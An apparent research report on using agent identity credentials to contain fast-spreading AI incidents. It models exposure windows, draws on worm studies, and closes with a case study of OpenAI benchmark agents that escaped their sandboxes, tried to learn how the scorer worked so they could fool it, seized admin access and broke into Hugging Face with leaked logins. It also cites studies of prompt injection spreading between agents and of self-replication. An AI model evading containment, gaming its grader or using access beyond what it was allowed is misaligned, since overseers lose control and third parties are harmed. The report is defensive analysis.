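# Agent identity credentials as a means of containing fast-moving AI incidents

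## Agent credentials and the case for using them in an emergency

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools and online services with little step-by-step human direction. Unlike a chatbot that only answers questions about flights, an agent can also search the airline's site, pay for the ticket and email the itinerary. Agents run around the clock and in parallel, and one agent may use dozens of websites for a single task. If it starts to malfunction during the task, each website's operator has to notice the problem and block the agent separately.

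An agent credential is a cryptographically verifiable statement about an agent. It can include who issued the credential, what the agent may do and what the agent runs on. Researchers, standards bodies and web companies have proposed that agents show such credentials to the services they deal with, roughly as a website shows its certificate to a browser. Most of their reasons concern fraud, disputed purchases and trust between strangers in ordinary commerce. Another reason is containment. If a group of agents is doing damage, whoever issued their credentials could withdraw them, and every service that checks credentials would then turn the whole group away.

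### The parties to a credential

Suppose a woman asks a shopping assistant to find and buy a second-hand bicycle. She is the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. The deployer is the company that runs the assistant for her and its other customers. Her running copy of the assistant, with her instructions and history, is an instance. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools and memory and runs it in a loop. The marketplace and the payment company are relying services if they check the agent's credential before dealing with it. The issuer, which may be the deployer or an independent registry, grants the credential and can withdraw it. If her agent engages a second agent to haggle with sellers, and the second engages a third to arrange delivery, the sequence of authorisations leading back to her is a delegation chain.

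### An identifier and its attributes

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposed giving each instance its own ID, where an instance is roughly one user's chat session. It proposed IDs at this level because copies of the same system behave differently. Users give them different instructions, attackers hijack some of them, and some malfunction. A service that can recognise only "the shopping assistant" must either tolerate one bad copy or refuse every customer who uses the assistant.

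An ID in their scheme has two parts. The first is an identifier of the form system:instance, so the woman's agent might carry something like "shopper-4:7f3a09". All instances of a system share the first half of the identifier, while the second half is unique to each instance. If the deployer replaces the underlying model, the first half should change. The second part of the ID is a set of attributes, which can be any information useful to someone dealing with the agent. Chan and colleagues suggest that deployers start with a system card (a document describing the system and its test results), a link to a database of past incidents, and the IDs of any instances that created this one or that it created. They would attach the user's identity only where the stakes are high, such as when a company connects an AI system to critical infrastructure.

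The instance half of the identifier lets a service refuse one misbehaving copy and keep serving the others. The system half makes population-level revocation possible, which means revoking every agent that shares an attribute such as a model version.

A service can rely on an ID only if four conditions hold: the ID arrives unaltered, its claimed author is its real author, it belongs to the instance that presents it, and the service trusts the author. An attacker can break the first condition by altering the ID in transit (tampering), the second by forging an ID in somebody else's name (ID spoofing), and the third by attaching a genuine ID to the wrong agent (instance spoofing). Chan and colleagues call an ID system verifiable if it defends against all three attacks, and they think existing technology could provide much of this defense. The encryption that already protects web traffic could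 guard against tampering, digital signatures against ID spoofing, and methods for binding origin claims to a piece of content against instance spoofing.

They set aside the fourth condition, and with it the question of whether an ID is accurate. An ID can pass every cryptographic check and still be inaccurate. They give the example of GPT-4. OpenAI had released new versions of the model but had not updated its system card by April 2024.

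Instance spoofing, in which one agent uses another's ID, is the attack that matters most in an emergency because it causes the wrong party's credentials to be revoked. One defence is attestation, which is cryptographic evidence of what software is running, usually rooted in hardware or a trusted host. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a design in which secure hardware holds the agent's keys and the model never has access to them, so neither a hijacked model nor malware on the same machine can copy them elsewhere. The design has not been fully implemented.

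### The malfunctioning agent

The emergency use of IDs comes from a short scenario in *IDs for AI Systems*, which credits the idea to Zittrain. A user runs an agent that recommends things to read, watch and buy. The agent continually interacts with search engines, discussion forums and shops, and shows each of them its ID. Then it goes wrong, perhaps by chance or perhaps through prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. Without its user's knowledge, it spams the forums, sends services malformed requests or more requests than they can handle, and tries prompt injections on other agents.

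The services notice the problem first. Each one flags the agent, stops dealing with it and uses the information in its ID to notify the deployer. The deployer then has several complaints about the same identifier, from companies that may never have been in contact with each other. It investigates the instance, shuts it down if necessary and tells the user.

In this example, the ID only serves to link complaints about the same agent. Without it, a forum and a shop would each report a nuisance, and nobody would know that the same agent caused both. The services don't warn each other, and the deployer ends the trouble by switching the agent off, which doesn't require revoking the credential. Under the containment proposal, the issuer also declares the credential invalid based on the pooled reports, so that services the agent has not yet reached refuse it too. If the issuer is not the deployer,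 it can do this even while the deployer is asleep.

Existing tools can partly contain a misbehaving agent. Many services give each program an API token, a secret string that identifies its requests, and can cancel the token if the agent misbehaves. A service can also block the IP address, the network address from which the requests come. Either measure protects only that service. The agent can move on to others, and because each service issues its own tokens, a forum and a shop cannot tell from them that they are dealing with the same agent. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, add that such tokens cannot tie a sub-agent to the agent that created it, and that IP addresses change and different users share them. Meunier and Major (2026) point out in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* that when an agent runs in the cloud, the platform owns the address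 and the agent's operator may only rent it, so a published list of addresses does little to show who is using them.

The user could turn the agent off herself if she noticed the problem. Chan and colleagues see IDs as a backup for people who leave many agents running unattended.

They also acknowledge several weaknesses in their scenario. It is unclear how much harm such disruption would do, and a deployer may ignore the complaints. Some agents have no deployer because their users run the model themselves on a rented server and answer to no one else. For these users the authors suggest an automated issuing service modelled on Let's Encrypt, which automated the creation of security certificates for websites, but they leave the details to future work. This service would help the agent gain access but would not provide anyone able to switch it off. Users can also lend an ID, or use it to obtain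 something for someone else, as adults buy alcohol for minors. A user can also escape an instance's record by copying its inputs by hand into a new instance, which breaks the link between the two.

They also recommend only limited experiments, and say services should still admit instances without IDs, though perhaps at a slower rate for things like financial transactions. This is sensible for everyday commerce, but it leaves a large gap in emergencies because an agent that has lost its credential can return without one.

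### The case in five premises

Put as an argument, the case for using credentials to contain an incident runs as follows.

1. The agents doing the damage carry credentials and present them.
2. The services they use check those credentials, and refuse or restrict agents that have none.
3. Someone notices the harm and connects it to a credential, or to an attribute that the agents' credentials share.
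4. Revocation reaches the services before most of the damage occurs.
5. Losing access to those services stops the harm.

If all five conditions hold, revoking the credentials contains the incident. The scenario of the recommending agent implicitly assumes the first three, and the fourth matters little there because a cooperative deployer shuts the agent down. The scenario also assumes the fifth, because an agent cannot spam forums without access to them. Containment is harder if the agent has already copied a database or works on machines its operator controls.

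Each premise can hold partially, and the shortfalls compound. Suppose 80 per cent of the misbehaving agents carry credentials and 80 per cent of the services they visit check them. If the two figures are independent, revocation can affect at most 64 per cent of the contacts, however quickly it arrives. The fourth premise depends on the exposure window, the time between the start of harmful activity and the moment the last service refuses the agent. Slow detection and slow revocation both lengthen that window.

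### Authentication, attribution and revocation

Discussions of agent identity tend to run three operations together, and the argument above needs them apart.

Authentication means checking, when an agent contacts a site, that the credential it presents is genuine and belongs to it. An agent that passes this check can still behave badly, for example by flooding the site with requests.

Attribution means tracing an action to an instance, a deployer or a principal, and some are much harder to trace than others. A log that records the identifier identifies the instance. The system half of the identifier, or an attribute, leads to the deployer. The principal's name, if recorded at all, is in the deployer's customer records. *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, by Chan and colleagues, therefore separates the agent's ID from identity binding, which means authenticating a legal person and linking that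 person to an agent. The paper compares identity binding to licence plates and the registry behind them. The link need not be public. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it when needed for legal action, much as internet providers share subscriber information in criminal investigations.

Revoking a credential means declaring it invalid before it expires. Quarantine is a milder measure in which services temporarily refuse or restrict an agent, and they can lift it if the alarm proves false. Both need only a stable identifier, a string that stays the same from one contact to the next and that every service reads in the same way. Because neither needs the owner's name, an agent can be cut off in minutes or less, while identifying its owner can take as long as a court process.

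Another scenario in *IDs for AI Systems* unfolds more slowly. A user has an agent create many sub-agents, possibly through different deployers, and each one makes scam phone calls. The telephone company records the ID behind every call. Police take the records to the deployers, perhaps after obtaining a warrant, and follow the links from the sub-agents to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues conservatively estimate that IDs would save time compared with tracing IP addresses through internet providers, but would not make possible anything that was impossible before. That estimate is fair for investigations, but when the goal is containment, saving time is the main benefit.

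### What exists in 2026

Agent credentials already work tolerably well inside a single organisation. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops digital identity standards, finds that existing methods cope when a company's own assistant queries the company's databases, because one identity system covers both. They fall short once an agent crosses into another organisation, where its identity is often just a client ID, a registration number that carries almost no information about the agent. Microsoft, Okta and others offer identity products for agents, but these interoperate poorly. South also calls revocation along delegation chains "largely unsolved".

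To make clear who did what, South proposes a token with separate entries for the user who delegated a task and the agent carrying it out. According to Ganesan, coding agents mostly log in with their developer's own keys and tokens instead. He cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers for the Model Context Protocol, a widely used way of connecting models to outside tools. Of these servers, 53 per cent relied on fixed keys or personal tokens, and 8.5 per cent used OAuth, the standard way for a user to grant a program limited access to an account. When an agent uses its developer's credentials, a service cannot tell the agent's actions from the developer's, so it cannot cut off the agent without cutting off the developer too.

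The main effort on the open web is Web Bot Auth, a protocol for signing automated requests. An agent's operator keeps a private key and publishes the matching public key at a fixed location on its domain (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Web Bot Auth*). The agent signs its requests with the private key and includes the web address where the public key is published. The receiving site fetches the public key, or uses a stored copy, and checks the signature. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, is developing the protocol. The draft by Meunier and Major, of Cloudflare and Google, is dated 1 September 2026.

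The draft supplies much less than the five premises require. It identifies an agent by the web address where the operator publishes its keys, and one address may cover every instance the operator runs. A valid signature proves that someone holding a published key signed the request, but not who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether it has permission for what it is doing. The protocol does nothing to stop an agent from abandoning its address and setting up another, because it is meant for honest clients that want sites to recognise them. It defines no revocation and gives a site no means of passing its opinion of an agent to another site, which coordinated refusal depends on. According to *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026), an ordinary scripted program can also use an authenticated agent identity, so a signature does not establish that an AI model is at work.

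Few agents use credentials so far. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) surveyed 30 deployed agents and found only one, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, that signed its requests cryptographically. It found no documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI for 21 of the 30, and six presented themselves to websites as ordinary Chrome browsers on home or local connections. Rijo (2026) reports in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* that Meta's Muse agent began signing some requests around 12 October 2026, a change that the security company DataDome detected before Meta had announced anything, though few requests yet carry a signature. *FP-Agent* (2026) observes that voluntary signing is ineffective for browsing agents that choose not to identify themselves. On present evidence, the first premise is therefore the weakest, especially for agents whose operators have something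 to hide.

Governments have begun to ask for more than voluntary signatures. In a 2026 guide on AI agents, the Cyberspace Administration of China called for a central registration platform where others could look up an agent's developer, deployment method and declared capabilities.

Companies are meanwhile working on the gap between operator and instance. Cloudflare's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) starts from the problem that a website can now often identify only an intermediary, not the user behind it. The company, which filters traffic for many websites, has introduced a Hashed User ID, a scrambled stand-in for a user's identity that lets a site act against one abusive account without shutting out everyone else who uses the same agent. According to Rijo's *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (2026), it has also announced a coalition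 to take agent identity to the standards bodies, without naming the members. The hash is close to the stable handle that revocation needs, but to work across many services it would have to be the same at every site, which would also let sites track the user from one to the next.

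## How quickly an incident has to be stopped

The time available for a revocation to take effect depends on whether the fault spreads beyond the agents that first had it.

### The exposure window as a sum

The exposure window, W, has five stages:

W = T(detection) + T(attribution) + T(decision) + T(propagation) + T(enforcement)

Detection ends when someone notices the harm. Attribution connects the harm to something that services can block. The decision stage ends when a person or a preset rule orders the block, and propagation ends when the order has reached every relying service. Enforcement ends when all of those services have acted on the order, including closing any session the agent already has open. Adding the stage times together assumes that each stage starts only after the previous one ends. If some stages overlap, the window is shorter than the sum.

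If services can block an agent by a pseudonymous handle, such as the instance's identifier, attribution adds only the time needed to find that handle, which may take a single log lookup. Investigators can continue the slower search for the owner's name while the block is in force, so that search doesn't add to the time needed to stop the incident.

In a hypothetical incident, detecting the harm takes ten minutes, finding the handle one, deciding five, propagating the order ten and enforcing it one, so the window is 27 minutes. If the services required a name first and getting it took two days, the window would be two days and 27 minutes, and no improvement in the network would noticeably shorten it.

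If an owner can get a new credential as soon as the old one is revoked, each one starts another window, and somebody then has to stop the owner, by name or by some other means.

The decision stage can be shortened too. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, puts a verification step between detection and response, and warns that some failures could move faster than people can make decisions. For accidental failures he recommends circuit-breakers, which are automatic interventions that people set up in advance and can quickly reset, like trading halts on a stock exchange. People then deliberate before the incident, when they set the rule. The drawback is that nobody reviews the particular case before the block takes effect.

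### Steady and self-spreading harm

Suppose 100 faulty agents each send ten spam messages a minute, and the fault does not spread. Harm is then proportional to the time taken to stop them, because each minute of delay adds 1,000 messages. They send 27,000 messages in 27 minutes and about 2.9 million in two days and 27 minutes.

A fault that passes from agent to agent behaves differently. If the number of affected agents doubles every d minutes, then after t minutes it is

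N(t) = N0 · 2^(t/d)

where N0 is the number at the start. With 100 agents and a doubling time of 30 minutes, there are 400 after one hour, 25,600 after four and about 6.5 million after eight. Half an hour lost at any stage doubles the final count, so a slow lawyer and a slow server do equal damage. An emergency order for the owner's name that somebody answered within eight hours would be quick by legal standards, and it would arrive after sixteen doublings.

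Solving the formula for time gives a deadline. To keep the count below a limit L, the whole window has to be shorter than d · log2(L/N0). In this example, holding the outbreak to 1,000 agents leaves about 100 minutes for all five stages together.

The cumulative harm grows just as steeply. If the number of misbehaving agents stays at 100 for four hours, the total is 400 agent-hours of misbehaviour, but if it starts at 100 and doubles every half hour, the total is about 18,400 agent-hours, half of them in the last 30 minutes.

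Real outbreaks run out of targets. The usual correction multiplies the growth rate by the share of the population not yet affected, which gives the S-shaped logistic curve:

N(t) = K / (1 + (K/N0 − 1) · 2^(−t/d))

Here K is the number of agents that the fault can reach at all. The table compares unlimited growth with a ceiling of 10,000.

| Time since start | No ceiling | Ceiling of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
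| 1 hour | 400 | about 390 |
| 2 hours | 1,600 | about 1,390 |
| 4 hours | 25,600 | about 7,210 |
| 8 hours | 6,553,600 | about 9,985 |

The ceiling limits the damage, so a faster response saves few additional agents once most of the targets have been compromised. Stopping this outbreak at two hours instead of four spares about 5,800 agents, while stopping it at six hours instead of eight spares about 220.

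Everything above depends on the assumed 30-minute doubling time. Computer worms provide the best evidence for measured rates and for testing how quickly a defence has to work.

### What worms required of their defenders

A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without human help. On 19 July 2001 the Code-Red worm infected almost 360,000 machines in fourteen hours. In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2003) used the outbreak to ask how fast any type of containment system would have to be. They defined reaction time as the time to detect the malicious activity, pass the information to every participant and activate the block, which does not include the time to identify the worm's author.

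Their simulated worm targeted 360,000 vulnerable machines scattered among the internet's 4.3 billion possible addresses, and each infected machine tried ten random addresses a second. They measured the share of vulnerable machines infected after 24 hours. Because a few early hits by chance can make one outbreak much worse than the average, they ran at least 100 simulations of each case and reported the 95th percentile. After four hours without defences, the average outbreak had infected 55 per cent of the vulnerable machines, but the 95th percentile was 80 per cent.

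One study compared two ways of blocking a worm. In address blocking, defenders list each infected machine and refuse its traffic. In content filtering, they identify a signature common to the worm's traffic and refuse anything that matches it, whichever machine sent it. To hold the infection to 1 per cent, defenders had to react within 20 minutes if they used address blocking, or within two hours if they used content filtering.

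The 20 minutes can be checked by hand. About one address in 12,000 belonged to a vulnerable machine, so an infected machine trying ten addresses a second found a victim roughly every 20 minutes. If defenders block each machine before it finds its first victim, the outbreak dies out. If they are slower, each machine infects more than one other on average, and given unlimited time the worm reaches every vulnerable machine. Defenders who block machines one by one face a new 20-minute deadline with every infection. With a content filter they face only one deadline, because the signature taken from the first infection stops all the later ones.

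Faster worms left much less time to react. When a worm made 100 infection attempts a second, address blocking had to take effect within 3 minutes to hold the infection to 10 per cent, and filtering within 18 minutes. At 1,000 attempts a second, even filtering had to take effect within 2 minutes.

All these figures assume that every machine takes part in the defence and is alerted at the same moment. Moore and colleagues then tested partial participation, using a map of real internet routes and a filter that reacted in two hours. With 75 per cent of customer networks filtering, the worm still infected over 25 per cent of the vulnerable machines. With only the 40 best-connected internet providers filtering, it infected under 5 per cent, because so much of other networks' traffic passes through them. A faster filter could not stop infections along paths it didn't cover. The 100 best-connected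 providers covered 99.7 per cent of the paths between networks, yet a worm making 100 attempts a second still reached at least 18 per cent of its targets through the remaining paths, even when the filter reacted in under a second.

Revoking agent credentials one instance at a time resembles blocking a worm by address, and revoking every agent that shares an attribute resembles filtering it by content. The parallel supports population-level revocation when a fault spreads quickly. It also suggests recruiting the few large platforms and payment companies that most agents pass through before the many small sites. But revoking by model version is less precise than content filtering, because a good worm signature matches only the worm, while many healthy agents run the same model version as the faulty ones.

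A much faster worm, Slammer (also called Sapphire), began to spread on 25 January 2003, while *Internet Quarantine* was awaiting publication. It exploited a flaw in Microsoft database software for which a patch already existed. In *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) measured a doubling time of 8.5 seconds in the first minute, against about 37 minutes for Code-Red. Slammer infected more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, and at least 75,000 in all. At that early rate, an outbreak grows more than a hundredfold during a one-minute delay in responding.

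The Slammer worm was easy to filter because its traffic was distinctive and used a port (a numbered channel for network traffic) that little else depended on. Within an hour many sites were blocking it. This relieved the congested networks but did nothing to limit the spread, since almost every susceptible machine was already infected. Sites did not need to know who had released the worm to block it. *Slammer Worm Dissection* (2003), a later article by the same researchers, reports that nobody had identified the worm's author or even the first infected machine.

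### How fast faults pass between AI agents

Nobody has yet measured a doubling time for a fault spreading freely among deployed AI agents. Researchers have measured parts of the process, mostly in simulations where time passes in steps or messages instead of minutes.

How quickly an incident has to be stopped depends partly on how readily an agent takes over another's bad behaviour. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested four model set-ups on 20 scenarios. The agents carried out prohibited actions in 0 to 5 per cent of normal tasks, but in 40 to 95 per cent of cases where they inherited half-finished unsafe work and only had to continue it. The rate was lower when the researchers asked for the same harm outright. A low rate of spontaneous failure is therefore a poor guide to what happens after the first failure. The researchers constructed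 the unsafe work for the test, and they state that they did not demonstrate a cascade running by itself.

Ordinary mistakes spread as well. In *From Spark to Fire (2026)*, a single planted error reached every agent in five of six frameworks for building teams of agents, including some with a reviewer agent. A deployer may be able to judge its exposure beforehand, because *From Local Errors to System Failures (2026)* found that measurements of how single agents respond to errors predict how strongly errors spread through one system compared with others. Neither result shows how many minutes an error takes to spread.

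Agents with different owners rarely work in one team, but they do read each other's files. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated groups of 30 personal assistants that could not contact one another and only read and wrote documents their users exchanged. Starting from three documents with planted instructions, the infection reached 60 to 80 per cent of assistants running on GPT-5.6 Luna and 90 to 100 per cent on the two most susceptible models. Assistants infected early on passed the instructions to between 1.3 and 2.1 others on average, which is enough for an outbreak to grow. Yet the number of infected assistants rose roughly linearly, by about one every two time steps, because assistants usually adopted the instructions when they read an infected document but didn't come across one very often.

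A doubling model assumes that every newly affected agent finds new contacts as fast as the earlier ones did, which isn't true of assistants that wait for their users to share a file. In the same experiments, one document written by an assistant went on infecting new readers for 41 time steps and accounted for 22 of the 30 infections in its run. Revoking that assistant's credentials would have left the document in circulation.

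*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studies ideas that agents persuade each other to adopt and pass on. Roughly, such an idea spreads exponentially only when each agent meets more than 1/p others, where p is the probability that a meeting transmits the idea. In the paper's chains of brief meetings, most infected agents passed the idea on about 55 per cent of the time, so two meetings each would be enough for exponential spread.

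Their threshold can be combined with the 20-minute result for worms. An agent that meets one other agent an hour and infects it 55 per cent of the time causes a new infection about every 110 minutes. Revoking such agents individually would contain the outbreak if each were revoked within that time of being infected. At one meeting a minute, the limit would be less than two minutes.

*Mind Viruses* also describes the risk as "real but currently limited". A short warning in an agent's standing instructions made it almost immune, and some models resisted without one. When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, the same methods failed to produce an idea that spread. On the real Moltbook, they found several attempts but no evidence of great success. The effect of the warning suggests another way to gain time, since warning healthy agents slows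 the spread without cutting any agent off.

The only timed measurement is of agents copying themselves onto other computers. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) started an agent on one machine and left it alone. In 2 hours and 41 minutes it produced a chain of working copies on three more machines on different continents, or about 54 minutes per copy. The researchers had deliberately made the target machines vulnerable and given each the powerful graphics processor a copy needs, so the measured time does not include finding such machines.

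Each copy in the chain made only one more, so the chain did not grow by doubling. If every copy had kept producing others at that pace, and every attempt had worked, their number would have doubled every 54 minutes. The model in the chain, Qwen3.6-27B, succeeded in 33 per cent of its separate trials on the first target. At that rate, with failures taking as long as successes, doubling would take a little over two hours. The 30-minute example is therefore faster than anything this experiment supports. That may soon change, because on the same task of copying another model's files, the success rate of Anthropic's Claude Opus rose from 6 per cent for the version released in May 2025 to 81 per cent for the one released in February 2026.

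### When speed is not what is scarce

Many AI incidents are slow. In the July 2026 intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI agents worked together for days through an unsanctioned message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports over 50 agents on the board within a few hours and about 1,200 by 13 July. The number doubled roughly once a day on average, partly because OpenAI launched new batches of agents.

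In an incident that lasts five days, cutting revocation's propagation time from an hour to a minute shortens the window by less than 1 per cent. Most of the window is spent detecting the incident or working out what is happening, and money spent on faster revocation would do more good if it went to those tasks. Credentials can also help with them by linking complaints from different services, but somebody still has to notice the harm and complain. A slow incident also leaves time for a person to check the evidence before blocking anyone, which weakens the case for automatic revocation as the general rule.

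This objection is right about most of the incidents on record, and designing every procedure around Slammer would be a mistake. A quick block still matters, because people deciding in the first hour cannot yet know whether they are watching a steady fault or the flat early part of an exponential curve. A quarantine that they can lift does little harm if the fault turns out to be slow, while waiting for a name could let a fast one double several times.

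Some harm happens too fast for any reaction to stop it. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, model a population of agents built on one shared model and conclude that no monitoring or intervention at run time can replace prevention against irreversible harm. This result depends heavily on the assumption that the controls cannot intercept the irreversible act itself. The assumption fails if, for example, a service can hold a payment for an hour before releasing it, so a fast revocation still helps. But if an agent can delete the only copy of a file in one step, revoking its credentials afterwards can only protect other files.

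## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion and the time taken to name its source

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face shut them out without knowing whose they were, and OpenAI took another week to realise that they were its own. The two companies later published accounts with dates, which provide a rare measurement of how long attribution takes when agents carry no identity credentials.

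OpenAI was using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym to test how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that should have kept them off the internet and apart from one another. There were 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and many agents stuck on these began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI (2026) first described the Hugging Face break-in as an attempt to steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who studied the agents' transcripts, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it.

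### Warnings before the intrusion

In its August 2026 technical report, OpenAI traces the trouble to the spring. Agents in training had begun leaving notes for one another in an internal service that supplied them with software packages, and some had used the service to reach the internet. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the service as a message board, as well as instances of forbidden internet access.

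On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the package service as a message board. The staff on call advised that the run did not have to stop.

By then OpenAI knew which evaluation was responsible and could have ended it, which is what a credential is supposed to make possible. The responders would have learned nothing new from a better identifier. In terms of the exposure window, detection and attribution were complete, but OpenAI made the wrong decision.

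Another chance came a week later, when the agents' activity overloaded the package service. On 5 July responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it. The tests resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders of that response did not know about the message board or what communication between the agents implied, although another team had seen some of that communication in May.

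The clean-up also showed that revoking a credential blocks only the actions that require it. Many of the agents had shared one credential for the package service, so no one could tell a misbehaving instance from the others by login alone. Responders removed the shared credential from new workloads, but within a day of the restart, agents were back on the internet and had a new message board, through routes that did not depend on that credential.

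### Containment without a name

On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face logins that people had accidentally exposed online, and shared them on the message board. Agents got into Hugging Face's internal systems the next day. According to Wijk and colleagues, about 700 of the 1,200 agents on the board eventually joined the attack. OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

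Much of this activity reached Hugging Face from outside OpenAI. The agents had taken over an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal and used it as their base. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the summary of Hugging Face's timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face recovered these actions from logs the agents had left in that base. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (noze, 2026) dates 44 per cent of the actions to Saturday 11 July.

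Sources suggest different dates for when Hugging Face detected the attack. Tom's Hardware, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the company ended the attack two days after detecting it, which would put detection on or about 11 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, dates detection to "earlier this week", which suggests Monday the 13th. Detection therefore took between a few hours and about two days. According to noze, several security tools picked up signs of the attack while it was going on, but nobody gave the alerts enough priority or connected them.

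Once Hugging Face realized it had an intruder, it closed the flaws, revoked the stolen credentials, cut off network access and rebuilt the affected machines. It did this without knowing who ran the agents or which model they used, because it controlled the credentials it had issued and the connections into its network. This is good evidence that a victim can cut agents off before anyone has identified their owner.

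The evidence is slightly weaker than it looks because Hugging Face may have been lucky. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons they could not establish, so the attack was already shrinking when Hugging Face shut it down.

Not knowing the source also made the recovery harder. According to Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*, which summarises a post-mortem by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure. This was partly because the agents had scattered benchmark code that staff could not reliably tell from genuine intrusion tools, so they rebuilt wherever they were in doubt. Had they known that the intruders were attempting the ExploitGym benchmark, they could have compared the suspicious files with it and perhaps kept some of those machines.

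### Nine days to a match

Hugging Face could tell early on that AI agents were behind the intrusion. They repeated steps that had already worked, followed skilled attacks with pointless commands and left thousands of lines of incoherent text in the logs. Hugging Face's disclosure of 16 July described an autonomous agent system that seemed to be built on security-research software, which was a good guess. The company could not say whether the model was a commercial one with its safeguards bypassed or one that anyone can download. It had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

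Hugging Face used its own AI tools to reconstruct the attack in hours rather than the days it would normally have expected, even though the commercial models it tried first refused to process the attackers' commands. Slow forensic work therefore does not explain the delay in naming the source. The reconstruction showed what the agents had done, but that was not enough to identify their operator.

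On 17 July OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer that had read the disclosure, contacted the company to ask whether the intruder had touched OpenAI's data. Neither company yet knew that OpenAI's own agents were responsible. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, puts this contact on 16 July, the date of the disclosure.

Two days later a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity around the package service, and responders connected it to ExploitGym. While investigating, they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. On 20 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the break-in, and the companies realised that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced the next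 day that it was responsible.

The table gives the time of each event relative to 04:38 on 11 July, when a Hugging Face server first disclosed internal data. The times come from OpenAI's technical report and, for the first and last recorded actions, from Hugging Face's timeline. Intervals are approximate where a report gives only the day.

| Date (UTC) | Event | Time from first breach |
|---|---|---|
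| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees message-board use and forbidden internet access | about 46 days before |
| 27 June | OpenAI staff trace an alert to ExploitGym and let the run continue | about 14 days before |
| 5 July, 19:50 | OpenAI opens a security incident over the package service | 5 days 9 hours before |
| 9 July, 02:28 | First action in Hugging Face's timeline | 2 days 2 hours before |
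| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server first discloses internal data | 0 |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last recorded action, after Hugging Face cuts network access | 2 days 10 hours after |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion, source unknown | about 5 days after |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer | about 6 days after |
| 19 July, 12:03 | Alert at OpenAI | 8 days 7 hours after |
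| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping the ExploitGym runs | 8 days 13 hours after |
| 20 July | The credentials match | about 9 days after |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its responsibility | about 10 days after |

Identifying the deployer took about nine days from the first breach and about a week from the end of the intrusion. The longest stretch was the 5 days and 22 hours between the last recorded action at Hugging Face and the alert at OpenAI. Hugging Face had the evidence during that time, but OpenAI did not know to look. After the alert, the match took between 12 and 36 hours.

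None of the published accounts attributes any of this delay to a court order or a privacy rule. OpenAI was running the agents for itself, so there was no customer whose identity needed protecting. The companies lacked a piece of information that both could recognise until the same stolen credentials turned up in both investigations. An agent's identifier would also let companies connect their investigations, without depending on what the agent happened to steal.

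### What a credential would have shortened

Identifying the agents' source faster would have done very little for Hugging Face's own containment. Hugging Face had cut the agents off a week before it learned their source, and knowing the source would not have helped it notice them sooner.

Identifying the source mattered a great deal for stopping the agents, since only OpenAI could switch them off. After Hugging Face shut them out, agents in OpenAI's tests continued to attack OpenAI's internal systems. On 19 July they gained administrator control of a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI began stopping the runs 5 hours and 34 minutes after that day's alert. If a mark on the traffic had led Hugging Face to call OpenAI at 14:14 on 13 July, and OpenAI had moved at the same pace, it would have begun stopping the runs at about 19:48 that evening, nearly six days earlier than it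 did and probably before the agents took over the cluster.

That is the best argument for a deployer mark, and on this point it is strong. With a readable mark and a phone number that someone answers, finding the deployer could take minutes. An outside complaint might also have been taken more seriously than the internal alert of 27 June. Staff can dismiss odd network traffic during a hacking test more easily than a call from a company whose servers their agents have entered.

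The agents would almost certainly not have presented an identity credential. They were using other people's logins, through routes that OpenAI didn't know existed, and had no reason to identify themselves. A rule that services should restrict agents without credentials would not have caught them either, because a valid user's login made them look like that user. The first premise of the containment argument, that the agents doing the damage carry credentials and present them, therefore fails in this case, even though the operator was a well-known company with no wish to hide.

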